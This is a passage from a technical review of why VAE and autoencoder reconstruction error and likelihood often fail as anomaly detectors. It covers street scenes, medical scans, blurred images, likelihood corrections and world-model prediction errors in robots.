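The study's set-up offers some indirect support, because the network reconstructed even "normal" test images that differed somewhat from its training crops. It trained on crops at full resolution but was tested on whole images of 1242 by 375 pixels squeezed into a square, which made cars about 3.3 times narrower for their height than in the crops.

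Even a good reconstruction can lose objects. Bogdoll and colleagues ran a car detector on original images and on their reconstructions. It often found fewer cars in the VAE's reconstructions, at every level of quality, and sometimes found none of the original ones. Occasionally it found more, up to twice as many. So the VAE lost or blurred some familiar objects while reproducing the look of unfamiliar scenes. Losing a distant car hardly changes the mean squared error, because the car covers few pixels.

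### A separate description for every patch

At 0.2 to 0.3 bits per pixel, Bogdoll and colleagues consider the VAE's pictures too poor for a remote operator. Yet even at 0.3 bits per pixel, the code for a 256 by 256 image has

$$256 \times 256 \times 0.3 \approx 19{,}700 \text{ bits}$$

The uncompressed image takes 24 bits per pixel, or about 1.6 million bits, so the code is 80 times smaller. Its 19,700 bits can still distinguish about $10^{5900}$ pictures, while 13 bits would be enough to identify any of the 7,481 training images. A code of this size therefore does not limit the decoder to scenes from the training set.

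The layout of the code also helps the autoencoder reconstruct unfamiliar objects. In the design by Ballé and colleagues, the encoder halves the width and height of the image four times, which leaves a grid of 16 by 16 positions. Each position mainly describes its own patch of 16 by 16 pixels, in about 77 bits. If a sofa is standing in the road, the patches along its outline contain edges, and the patches inside contain shading and texture, all of which also occur on cars, kerbs and house fronts. The decoder can therefore draw the sofa patch by patch without ever having seen one.

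Training encourages the network to generalise to new scenes. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so each filter learns from every part of every image. The 750,000 crops contain 256 patches each, or about 190 million in total. Many crops show only a piece of a car or a stretch of wall, so the network has little chance to learn what a whole street looks like. The loss also averages over all patches, including rare ones. A network that could reconstruct only roads and cars would have large errors on shop signs and bicycles, so training favours one that can handle any patch.

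### Testing the explanation with local features

*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) tests whether local features are enough to explain why image models work on unfamiliar images. It compares two models that predict an image one pixel at a time. The full model can use all the earlier pixels, while the local model can use only the 24 earlier pixels within three rows and columns of the one being predicted. Both were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Each model's score is the number of bits it needs to store each colour value without loss, so lower is better.

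| Test images | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| House numbers | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Faces | 3.33 | 3.35 |

The wider view helped on photographs of the kind the model was trained on, but made almost no difference on the other two kinds of images. When the models were trained on pictures of clothing, the local model did slightly better than the full one on handwritten characters. Almost all the knowledge that carried over to new kinds of images was therefore about neighbouring pixels.

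The same work then removed the effect of local features by dividing the full model's probability for an image by the local model's. Using this ratio instead of the full model's probability raised the ROC-AUC from 0.602 to 0.949 for detecting faces among CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 0.113 to 0.969 for detecting house numbers. This is good evidence that local features had obscured the difference between the image collections, although it comes from pixel-by-pixel models, not autoencoders.

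Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh also report results for codecs built on VAEs. One of them, HiLLoC, compressed faces to 3.54 bits per value after training on CIFAR-10 and 3.52 after training on ImageNet, a much more varied collection of photographs. The difference was larger for ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which took 4.89 bits after training on CIFAR-10 and 4.20 after training on ImageNet. Even 4.89 was well below the 6.58 bits of the common PNG format. For Bit-Swap, another VAE codec, training on CIFAR-10 caused a larger increase, from 4.23 bits to 5.37.

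These codecs are lossless, so their reconstruction error is zero for every image, and only the length of the code can show that an image is unfamiliar. Code length could also partly show this in a lossy codec such as the one for street scenes, which can use extra bits on a difficult picture. An engineer who looked only at reconstruction error would miss those extra bits. Code length is not a reliable sign of unfamiliarity either, because HiLLoC needed fewer bits for unfamiliar house numbers (2.29) than for new CIFAR-10 photographs (3.32).

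### Learning to copy

If a network reconstructs every patch well, it is close to computing the identity map, the function that returns its input unchanged. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) studied when networks learn this function from limited data. They trained several networks to reproduce 60,000 handwritten digits, then tested them on other images. All the networks reproduced new digits and blends of digits. On images unlike digits, a 20-layer convolutional network still made reasonably good copies, but fully connected networks, in which a separate weight links each input to each output, did not.

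A network with one layer and a single filter of 5 by 5 pixels shows why an autoencoder can reconstruct images it was not trained on. The network computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of the 25 input pixels around it, using the same 25 weights everywhere. Perfectly reconstructing a single image of 28 by 28 pixels requires this sum to equal the centre pixel at every position, which gives 784 equations for only 25 unknown weights. If 25 of the image's 5 by 5 patches are linearly independent, the only solution is a weight of 1 on the centre pixel and 0 on the others, and a filter with these weights copies any image.

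A fully connected layer has 784 weights for each output pixel, and one image gives only one equation for them. Even 60,000 digits leave some weights undetermined, because the corner pixels are always black. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved that a fully connected layer trained on one image copies only the part of a new input that is proportional to that image and turns the rest into random noise.

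When training data are scarce, the result depends on the network's depth. Trained on a single picture of a 7, convolutional networks of up to about five layers learned to copy their inputs quite accurately, whereas a 20-layer network produced a 7 for every input. Convolutional networks can therefore generalise far too well for anomaly detection, though not all of them do.

None of these networks had a bottleneck or served as a detector. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) reports the problem in detectors. The researchers trained networks on 15 categories of industrial products and materials, such as bottles, and tested them on defective ones. Instead of pixels, the networks reconstructed features, which are numbers that an image classifier computes from a picture. As training went on, the loss kept shrinking, but the ROC-AUC rose to a peak and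 then fell sharply. By the end, the networks also reconstructed the defects, which the paper calls the "identical shortcut".

The copying shortcut depended on how varied the normal data were. When You and colleagues trained a separate fully connected network for each category, detection kept improving as the loss fell. When they trained one network on all 15 categories, the loss was lower but detection was much worse. They explain that copying becomes the easier solution when the normal data are complicated. Street scenes are also very varied, so a detector for them may be especially prone to copying.

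Recent papers still discuss this problem. *BoRAD* (2026) attributes it to excess capacity, which lets a network preserve whatever it receives instead of learning what normal inputs have in common. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026) avoids reconstruction for this reason and trains a model to predict data from earlier data.

### Compressible images and familiar images

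A bottleneck does limit what a codec can reproduce, but the limit need not depend on whether an image is familiar. Lieberman, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Image Compression*, show this for a linear autoencoder, which, like PCA, keeps the directions with the most variance. One can describe any image as a sum of waves, where slow waves give the broad shapes and fast waves give the fine detail. In natural photographs, most of the variance is in the slow waves, so with $r$ latent dimensions and $K$ colour channels, the autoencoder keeps roughly the waves for which

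$$i^2 + j^2 \le \frac{r}{\pi K}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ count how often the wave repeats across the width and the height of the image. With 10,000 latent dimensions and three colour channels, the limit is about 33 repeats. In an image 256 pixels wide, the autoencoder then keeps waves down to about eight pixels long and drops everything finer. It does this for streets, faces and X-rays, so an unfamiliar object has a high reconstruction error only if it contains a lot of fine detail.

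Lieberman and colleagues then measured real codecs, including one of the same type as the street-scene VAE. They trained this codec on ordinary photographs and tested it on photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, each at five strengths. It reconstructed photographs with added snow almost as well as clean ones, even though the snow covers the whole scene. It did much worse on shot noise, the random speckle of a camera in poor light. The PSNR was only in the low 20s for the weakest noise and never above 14 for the strongest.

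JPEG and JPEG2000 showed the same pattern. Neither format is trained on normal images, so their errors can't reflect how familiar an image is. Their errors were high on noise because random speckle is hard to compress. The VAE's similar results suggest that its error also mostly measured how compressible an image was. A detector built on such a codec would probably flag noisy camera images more readily than images of an unexpected object, such as a sofa in the road.

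### Image-generator VAEs on medical scans

Much larger tests of generalisation now exist, because most image generators contain a VAE. The generator works in the VAE's latent space, and the decoder turns the result into a picture. These VAEs have spatial codes and train on huge collections of everyday images. Researchers who want to generate medical images have checked whether they can use the same VAEs for scans.

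In an early test, *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) passed 1,000 chest X-rays through the VAE of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The average PSNR was 35.1 for X-rays from one collection and 31.5 for those from another. A PSNR of 35 corresponds to a typical error of less than 2% of the brightness range. The reviewers found no changes to the diagnostic content that they considered a potential problem, but almost all of the small text printed on the X-rays became illegible. Letters depend on the exact arrangement of thin strokes, which can be lost with little effect on the average error.

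*UniMedVL* (2025) tested the VAE of a newer generator, FLUX, on eight kinds of medical image, from microscope slides to ultrasound. The PSNR was between 33.6 and 37.3. Further training on medical images lowered it for five of the eight kinds, so the lack of medical training was not limiting the VAE. In three enlarged examples, a bowel polyp, a patterned skin lesion and a bone fracture remained visible after reconstruction. Like the two street scenes, these examples are only a few pictures judged by eye.

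Reconstruction quality varies with the type of image. *SD-FSMIS* (2026) measured a PSNR of 34.2 for Stable Diffusion's VAE on magnetic resonance images of the abdomen, but only 27.5 on computed tomography (CT) scans. The evidence for smaller codecs is less direct. *Deeply-Conditioned Image Compression via Self-Generated Priors* (2025) trained codecs on ImageNet photographs and found that they still outperformed older designs on images of skin and blood cells.

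The most thorough comparison is in *Foundation VAEs for 3D CT Reconstruction, Augmentation, and Generation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026). They tested seven video VAEs on CT scans, treating the slices of each scan as video frames, and compared the results with those of two VAEs trained on medical images. One was MAISI, which was developed using 37,243 CT scans. The other came from *MedVAE* (2025), which reported good reconstructions of wrist X-rays without training on X-rays of bones and joints. The table gives the average PSNR.

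| CT scans | Seven video VAEs | MedVAE | MAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 29.6 to 31.8 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| Pancreas | 35.3 to 40.4 | 36.0 | 37.0 |
| Liver | 36.5 to 40.3 | 34.1 | 37.4 |
| Kidney | 36.6 to 41.4 | 33.8 | 37.1 |

Six of the seven video VAEs did better than both medical VAEs on all four sets of scans. The errors were mostly in the scans' grainy noise, and the boundaries of organs and tumours stayed in place.

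To check the tumours separately, Chen and colleagues trained networks to outline them, using either original or reconstructed scans, and scored the overlap with experts' outlines from 0 to 100. For lung tumours, the average score was 66.4 with original scans and between 67.0 and 71.9 with reconstructions from the seven video VAEs. For pancreatic tumours, it was 42.8 with originals and between 36.7 and 47.2 with reconstructions. The scores varied so much between patients that the small gains may mean little, but the reconstructions clearly preserved the tumours even though the VAEs had not been trained on medical scans.

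Compared with the two street scenes, this is much stronger evidence that a good VAE can reproduce things it has not learned about. However, the makers of image generators gather training pictures from the web, which may include some X-rays or scans. These tests also did not use the VAEs as anomaly detectors, and whether a detector would flag an image with a PSNR of 35 depends on the errors for everyday photographs. But if a user treated healthy scans as normal data and tumours as anomalies, a VAE that preserves tumours this well would produce little reconstruction error to detect them by.

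### A robot car that sees familiar corridors

Some systems do replace unfamiliar objects with familiar ones. *Fast Training-free Perceptual Image Compression* (2025) describes a codec that sharpens its output with an image generator trained only on bedrooms. Given a picture with a little boy in it, the codec turned him into a piece of furniture. Anomaly detectors based on reconstruction error rely on this kind of failure.

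McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, deliberately produced a milder version of this effect. Their small robot car used a network to predict collisions from camera images, but the predictions became unreliable in buildings the network had not been trained on. They therefore passed the images through a VAE first, which they had trained on about 53,000 images from one building. In a second building, the VAE changed the colour and shininess of the floor to match the first but kept doors and obstacles in place, so the collision network received images like those in its training data.

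The robot's VAE differs from the street-scene codec largely in its code. It compressed each image of 64 by 36 pixels in three colours, or 6,912 numbers, to only 32 numbers. These have to describe the whole view, with none reserved for a particular patch, so the decoder must supply most of the detail from what it has learned.

McAllister and colleagues found that this VAE was not a good detector, even though its output differs visibly from an unfamiliar input. They calculated the probability of each image under the VAE, and the values for the two buildings overlapped considerably. This is probably because a code of 32 numbers also loses much of the detail in familiar images, so their errors are high too and a floor of the wrong colour does not stand out. Other agents with small codes have clearly higher errors in unfamiliar situations, so whether detection works also depends on how much the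 new situation differs from the old.

The latent codes did not clearly separate the two buildings either. Most images from the second building had codes that were rare among the training images, but few were in regions where no training images fell. The decoder had therefore learned to turn most of these codes into views of the first building.

The probabilities were also a poor guide to danger. In one test, the robot requested human help whenever the VAE assigned an image too low a probability. With the threshold set so that the robot drove by itself half of the time, this rule prevented 23.6% of crashes in the second building. The collision network without any VAE prevented 85.3%. Requesting help at random would have prevented roughly half, so the rule did worse than chance, and the VAE must often have assigned relatively high probabilities to the images before a crash. One possible reason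 is that a robot about to hit a wall sees little except the wall, and a plain surface is easy to reconstruct.

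## Blurred photographs and simple images that are reconstructed better than normal ones

A VAE sometimes reconstructs anomalies better than normal inputs, especially when the anomalies have less fine detail than the normal data, as blurred photographs do. Reconstruction error then ranks the two in the wrong order, and the ROC-AUC falls below 0.5, as it did for the handwritten 1s in An and Cho's experiment.

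### A test on degraded photographs

Yamaç and colleagues tested whether reconstruction error can separate clean photographs from degraded ones. They trained a small autoencoder on 8,693 clean photographs, then trained the same network again with their push-and-pull penalty for reproducing altered inputs. They compared both with the VAE from Stable Diffusion, which they used without further training.

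One part of the test used 200 video frames, each in a sharp version and five increasingly blurred ones. The VAE's average PSNR was 27.59 on the sharp frames and rose with every step of blur, reaching 37.01 at the strongest. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the squared errors for a typical frame are

$$10^{-2.759} \approx 0.00174 \quad\text{(sharp)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10^{-3.701} \approx 0.00020 \quad\text{(blurred)}$$

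The error fell almost ninefold. The ROC-AUC was 0.355 for the weakest blur and 0.035 for the strongest, so a randomly chosen sharp frame had a higher error than a randomly chosen strongly blurred one about 97% of the time.

The whole test had 16 settings, which also included rain, underwater scenes and random noise. The table gives the average ROC-AUC for each type of degradation.

| Degradation (settings) | Plain autoencoder | VAE | Push-and-pull |
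|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (7) | 0.568 | 0.133 | 0.889 |
| Rain (5) | 0.440 | 0.791 | 0.946 |
| Underwater (3) | 0.295 | 0.449 | 0.967 |
| Noise (1) | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| All 16 | 0.504 | 0.452 | 0.929 |

All three models detected the noise, but only the push-and-pull version did well on the other kinds of degradation. It had an advantage on blur and noise because its training included photographs with artificial blur and noise. It was not trained on rain or underwater scenes, so its results on those are better evidence that it can detect new kinds of degradation.

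The choice of normal images also affected the results. For rain, underwater scenes and one of the blur settings, the normal images were crops from unrelated photographs of very high resolution, which tend to have more fine detail per pixel. When Yamaç and colleagues tested the same 200 blurred photographs against two sets of normal images, the plain autoencoder's ROC-AUC was 0.411 against sharp versions of the same scenes and only 0.162 against the unrelated crops. The results for rain and underwater scenes may therefore be partly due to differences between the normal and degraded sets of photographs rather than the degradation.

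Yamaç and colleagues attribute the VAE's reversed scores to its probabilistic training, which makes it lose detail in clean images. But the VAE also compresses images far more than the other two models. Its code has one number for every 48 in the image, while theirs have 36, so the test can't separate the effects of the training objective and the smaller code. The plain autoencoder's code is so large that the model copies almost everything, with a PSNR of about 63 on both the sharp frames and the most blurred ones.

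### Why images with little detail have low errors

A compressed code mostly loses fine detail, as in the linear autoencoder that Lieberman and colleagues analysed. If $r$ is the part of an image $x$ that the code discards, the reconstruction is roughly $x - r$ and the squared error is the average of $r^2$. Blur preserves broad shapes but weakens fine detail. If it multiplies $r$ by $a$, it multiplies the error by $a^2$, so weakening the lost detail to a third of its strength cuts the error to a ninth.

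One example is an autoencoder that replaces every block of four pixels with their average. The table shows what it does to four blocks.

| Block | Pixels | Reconstruction | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textured | 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Textured, then blurred | 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Flat grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Flat grey with a scratch | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.0075 |

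An autoencoder trained on textured normal images can reconstruct a flat grey image with almost no error, even if the training data contained nothing like it, because the grey image has no fine detail to lose.

Noise has the opposite effect, because it adds fine detail that the code can't hold. The test by Yamaç and colleagues allows a rough check. The added noise had a standard deviation of 25 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which is a variance of 0.0096 on a scale of 0 to 1. The VAE's error on the clean versions of these photographs was about 0.0022. If the VAE discarded all the noise, its error on the noisy versions should be the sum of these, about 0.0118. The measured error was 0.0130. Rain also adds fine detail, as thin streaks, which probably explains why the VAE did better on rain than on blur.

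A detector that flags unusually low errors instead of high ones would catch most of the blurred photographs but miss the noise and most of the rain. A detector could also flag both extremes, but an anomaly that removes some detail and adds some elsewhere could still have an ordinary error.

### Screw threads and scratches

The scratched block in the table has a lower error than the normal textured one. The same problem occurs in factories, where one part can have both smooth and complicated surfaces. Matsubara, Hama and colleagues (2018) studied it in *Deep Generative Model using Unregularized Score for Anomaly Detection with Heterogeneous Complexity*, using photographs of screw holes from a production line. Normal screw threads look different in every photograph, depending on the light and where the groove starts. A VAE therefore tended to give normal threads a higher anomaly score than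 the flat metal around them, where a small scratch could go unnoticed.

Their decoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for every pixel, as in An and Cho's reconstruction probability. Apart from a constant, the usual anomaly score is then

$$D_{KL} + \sum_i \log \sigma_i + \sum_i \frac{(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

The decoder predicts a large $\sigma_i$ where its reconstruction is likely to be inaccurate, so the middle term is high for any complicated surface, whether or not it has a defect. Matsubara and colleagues drop the first two terms and keep only the third, which measures the squared error relative to the predicted variance. In the example above, suppose the decoder predicts a variance of 0.04 for textured blocks and 0.001 for flat ones. Dividing the squared errors by these variances gives 1 for the normal texture and 7.5 for the scratch, so the scratch correctly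 gets the higher score.

On the screw holes, this change raised the ROC-AUC from 0.735 to 0.869, while a plain autoencoder scored by squared error reached 0.713. On photographs of gear teeth, which look more alike, it made almost no difference (0.926 to 0.930). These are the best results among several network sizes, so an engineer without labelled defects for choosing the size might do worse.

### The same reversal in likelihoods

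Researchers found a similar reversal in likelihoods before the test on degraded photographs. The likelihood of an input is the probability, or probability density, that a model assigns to it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that flagging inputs with a low likelihood can fail badly as a way to detect anomalies. They trained several kinds of model on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and every model assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers (the SVHN collection) than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, likewise assigned higher likelihoods to the handwritten digits of MNIST.

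Nalisnick and colleagues looked most closely at Glow, a model that turns images into codes of the same size through exactly reversible steps. After training on CIFAR-10, it needed 3.46 bits per colour value for new CIFAR-10 photographs, 2.39 for house numbers and only 0.59 for images of a single colour. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models did not help correct this ranking.

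A simple Gaussian model shows how this can happen. Suppose the model fits $n$ pixels with the correct mean and a variance of $\sigma^2$ for each. For other images with the same mean but a variance of $s^2$, the average log-likelihood is

$$-\frac{n}{2}\left(\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A Gaussian's density is higher for images that vary less, and highest for an image exactly equal to the mean. But such an image would be a very unusual sample. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all samples lie far from the mean, because each pixel deviates from it a little and the deviations add up.

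Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for a simplified version of Glow and found that it fits the data. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they "sit inside of" CIFAR-10, in the researchers' words. Moving all pixel values closer to mid-grey raised the likelihood of both kinds of image.

Xiao, Yan and Amit measured the effect for VAEs in *Likelihood Regret* (2020). When they used likelihood as an anomaly score, its ROC-AUC was 0.201 for detecting digits with a VAE trained on clothing, and 0.193 for detecting house numbers with one trained on CIFAR-10. Changing β between 0.1 and 10 made little difference. But simple images do not always get high likelihoods. The VAE trained on clothing assigned low likelihoods to most images of a single flat shade (ROC-AUC 0.928), perhaps because pictures of clothing nearly always have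 a black background.

### How likelihood differs from reconstruction error

A model can assign higher likelihoods to anomalies than to normal images without reconstructing the anomalies better. Like the lossless codecs, Glow reconstructs every image exactly, yet it assigns higher likelihoods to house numbers than to photographs. In a VAE, the likelihood depends on the KL term and the kind of distribution the decoder outputs, as well as on reconstruction error.

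Many VAEs for black-and-white images use a Bernoulli decoder, which outputs a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each pixel and assigns a pixel of brightness $x$ the log-likelihood

$$x\log\lambda + (1-x)\log(1-\lambda)$$

If the reconstruction is perfect, $\lambda = x$, so a black pixel contributes 0 and a mid-grey one contributes −0.69. An image of 784 pixels totals 0 if it is all black and about −543 if it is all mid-grey, although the squared error is zero in both cases. This decoder therefore gives digits on a black background a higher score than grey clothing, even when it reconstructs both perfectly.

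Xiao and colleagues found that the VAEs' reconstructions of digits and house numbers were surprisingly good. This suggests that reconstruction error would also be a weak anomaly score for these images, but pictures alone can't show whether the errors were lower than on normal images. They also tested the score by Denouden and colleagues, which adds reconstruction error to the Mahalanobis distance of the code. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its ROC-AUC was 0.279 for house numbers and 0.027 for MNIST digits, so it usually rated these simple images as more normal than the CIFAR-10 images.

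### Codes for fine detail and codes for content

Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, 2021) attribute the high likelihoods to shared low-level features such as edges, much as Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh did for pixel-by-pixel models. Their VAEs have several layers of codes. The lower layers mostly hold fine detail, and the higher ones hold more of the content. They trained one VAE on images of clothing and another on digits, then gave both the same images. The lower layers of the two networks responded similarly, and the higher layers much less so.

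The lower layers also dominate the likelihood, because they contain many more numbers and the KL term sums over all of them. Havtorn and colleagues add that the role of low-level features explains why the effect usually occurs in only one direction. A model trained on complicated images has to learn a wide range of features, including those that simple images need. A model trained on digits lacks the features to describe clothing, so it assigns clothing a low likelihood.

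They then removed the information in the lower layers, so the model filled in likely detail based on the higher layers. In portraits, sunglasses first turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared. A VAE trained on clothing had reconstructed digits well, but when their fine detail was no longer encoded, the reconstructions looked more like clothing.

The anomaly score is the difference between the VAE objective's values for the normal reconstruction and the reconstruction with filled-in detail. A large difference means that the content of the image does not predict its detail, which suggests an anomaly. For digits among clothing, this score raised the ROC-AUC from 0.268 to 0.964. For house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs, the ROC-AUC was 0.811, or 0.891 with a deeper VAE. These figures use the number of removed layers that worked best for each set of anomalies, which a user would not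 know in advance.

Havtorn and colleagues point out that their score would probably fail on anomalies that differ from normal images only in low-level detail. A blurred photograph is one such anomaly, since it shows ordinary objects with some detail missing.

### Correcting for complexity

Several other methods keep the trained model and change only the score. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) corrects the likelihood for how simple the image is. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the experiment behind this correction, which starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly averages neighbouring pixels, making the image simpler at each step. Simpler images tended to get higher likelihoods.

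The correction measures complexity by compressing the image with an ordinary lossless format such as PNG. The score is the number of bits that the model needs for the image minus the number that the compressor needs:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Suppose the compressor needs 3.5 bits per colour value for a house number and 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Subtracting these from Glow's figures of 2.39 and 3.46 gives scores of −1.11 and −2.04, so the house number now looks more anomalous. The model's advantage over a general-purpose compressor is larger for the kind of image it was trained on.

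The correction worked very well with Glow, where the ROC-AUC was 0.998 for digits among clothing and 0.950 for house numbers among photographs. It takes almost no extra computing time, but it was less reliable when Xiao and colleagues applied it to VAEs, where the results depended heavily on the compressor. For digits among clothing, the ROC-AUC was 0.946 with PNG but 0.553 with JPEG2000.

Random noise caused the worst failure. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the VAE's likelihood alone separated noise from photographs perfectly, but the PNG correction lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.032. Noise is almost impossible to compress, so the correction subtracts a very large number from the noise's score. Xiao and colleagues explain that a VAE's likelihoods differ less between kinds of image than Glow's do, so the correction can outweigh those differences.

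### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues proposed a score called likelihood regret, which measures how much a VAE's likelihood for one image improves when the encoder is adjusted to fit that image. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the log-likelihood of the image with the trained VAE.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder by gradient descent to make the VAE objective as high as possible for this image alone.
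3. Estimate the log-likelihood again and subtract the first estimate from the second.

For a normal image, the encoder should already be close to the best one, so adjusting it brings only a small improvement. For an unfamiliar image, the encoder is likely to produce a poor code, which leaves more room for improvement. The decoder has to stay fixed because it could otherwise learn to reproduce any image. When Xiao and colleagues adjusted both the encoder and the decoder, the ROC-AUC for detecting digits among clothing images fell from 0.988 to 0.124.

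The table compares the scores on their VAEs.

| Normal data | Anomalies | Likelihood | Complexity correction (PNG) | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | 0.201 | 0.946 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flat colours | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.714 |
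| CIFAR-10 | Rooms and buildings | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.691 |

Likelihood regret was the only one of the three that never fell below 0.5. It was still weak on faces and on photographs of rooms and buildings, which have textures similar to those in CIFAR-10. It is also slow, because each image needs its own round of optimisation. Xiao and colleagues measured about 0.3 seconds per image, roughly as long as a careful estimate of the likelihood takes.

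Likelihood regret relies on the encoder doing worse on unfamiliar images than on normal ones. This does not hold for a linear VAE, where the best encoder for the training data is also the best for every other input, so no adjustment can improve it. Likelihood regret is then zero everywhere, even for points extremely far from the training data.

### Correcting for brightness and contrast

Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues (2022), in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, remove the advantage that black or white pixels have over grey ones. They calculate the log-likelihood an image would have if the decoder reconstructed it perfectly, and subtract this from its actual log-likelihood. In the Bernoulli example, the all-black image and the all-grey one then both score 0. For decoders where no formula gives this correction, they use the average probability that the decoder assigns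 to each correct pixel value in the training images instead.

They also stretch the contrast of every image before the VAE receives it. If $P_5$ and $P_{95}$ are the brightness values below which 5% and 95% of the image's values lie, each value becomes

$$x_i' = \min\left(\max\left(0,\ \frac{x_i-P_5}{P_{95}-P_5}\right),\ 1\right)$$

This gives pale and high-contrast images a similar range of brightness, so an image can no longer get a high likelihood just for being close to grey. It can't restore fine detail that blur has removed.

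With both corrections, a VAE trained on clothing separated digits from clothing perfectly. For a VAE trained on faces, the ROC-AUC for four other collections of images rose from 0.47–0.79 to 0.85–0.88. Contrast stretching was essential for colour photographs, and it helped even when applied only to test images. Scoring an image was 50 to 100 times faster than with likelihood regret.

Chauhan and colleagues also tested the older corrections on nine collections of images. The complexity correction again failed on noise for several VAEs. It worked well for house numbers when the VAE was trained on CIFAR-10, but much less well for CIFAR-10 when the VAE was trained on house numbers. Likelihood regret did better than their method on some pairs of collections, but their method was as good or better on average.

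All the methods did relatively poorly with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that VAE likelihoods suit datasets whose main object is always in about the same place, such as portraits or traffic signs. The animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 appear in many positions and sizes, so a VAE has less of a fixed layout to learn. The researchers expect their corrections to be more useful for medical scans, where the body is usually in a standard position.

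## Robot and game agents whose reconstruction error does reveal unfamiliar situations

Some robots and game-playing agents contain an autoencoder whose error rises clearly when something unfamiliar happens. Domberg and Schildbach (2025) argue in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* that this should be true of autoencoders in general. Their reason is that designers keep the latent space as small as the training data allow, so reconstruction quickly gets worse on other data. They propose using the error as a safety check that could trigger an emergency stop. Their experiments support the safety check better than the general claim about autoencoders, because the error they measure comes from predicting the future as well as from reconstruction.

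### How a world model works

The agent, DreamerV3, learns by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and favouring those that earn a higher numerical reward. At the same time, it trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. An encoder turns the current observation (a camera image or a list of sensor readings) into a code. Another network predicts the next code from this code, a memory of earlier steps and the chosen action. A decoder then turns the predicted code into a predicted observation.

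Engineers usually discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach keep it running. At each time step $t$ it predicts the next 16 observations, and they later compare these with the real ones:

$$e_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left|\hat{x}_{t+i}-x_{t+i}\right|$$

They calculate the same error for the reward.

Prediction error differs from reconstruction error because the predicting network has not seen the observation it has to produce. Suppose an object at position 5 has been moving one metre per step, and a gust of wind pushes it to 8. An autoencoder that copies everything receives 8, outputs 8 and has no error. A world model that has seen the object's motion only up to position 5 predicts 6, so its error is 2, however good its encoder and decoder are at copying.

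Predicting many steps ahead makes some changes easier to notice. If a falling object normally gains 0.2 metres per second at each step, a 50% increase in gravity raises this to 0.3. The predicted speed is then wrong by 0.1 metres per second after one step and by 1.6 after sixteen, and the average error over the sixteen steps is 0.85.

### Falling walkers and a quadcopter hit with a broomstick

Domberg and Schildbach trained an agent to make a simulated two-legged figure walk, then raised gravity by 50%. The figure dropped to its knees, and the error rose each time it fell again. In another simulation, they tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow while the arm was holding a ball at a target location, and the average error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0.

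They also tested a simulated Moon lander that the agent saw only as images. When a sudden force pushed the lander, its real and predicted positions diverged, then slowly converged. Later the lander drifted so far to the right that it vanished from the predicted images. They also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick while it flew around a one-metre square. The error peaked, then returned to its earlier level.

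These are single demonstrations without a threshold, detection rates or an actual emergency stop. The robot arm's error peaked at about 1.5 while the arm was healthy and still fetching the ball, higher than after the fault. A threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have stopped the healthy arm. The reward error rose sharply after the fault, so it may be the better signal in this case.

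A follow-up by Domberg and Schildbach (2026), *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, does set a threshold. The agent flags any observation or reward error more than three standard deviations from its recent average, then retrains itself instead of stopping. When Domberg and Schildbach moved an agent from simulation to a real model car, the observation error rose immediately. But when they put socks on the rear wheels to reduce grip, the average error barely changed, although the car sometimes spun and earned about 20% less reward.

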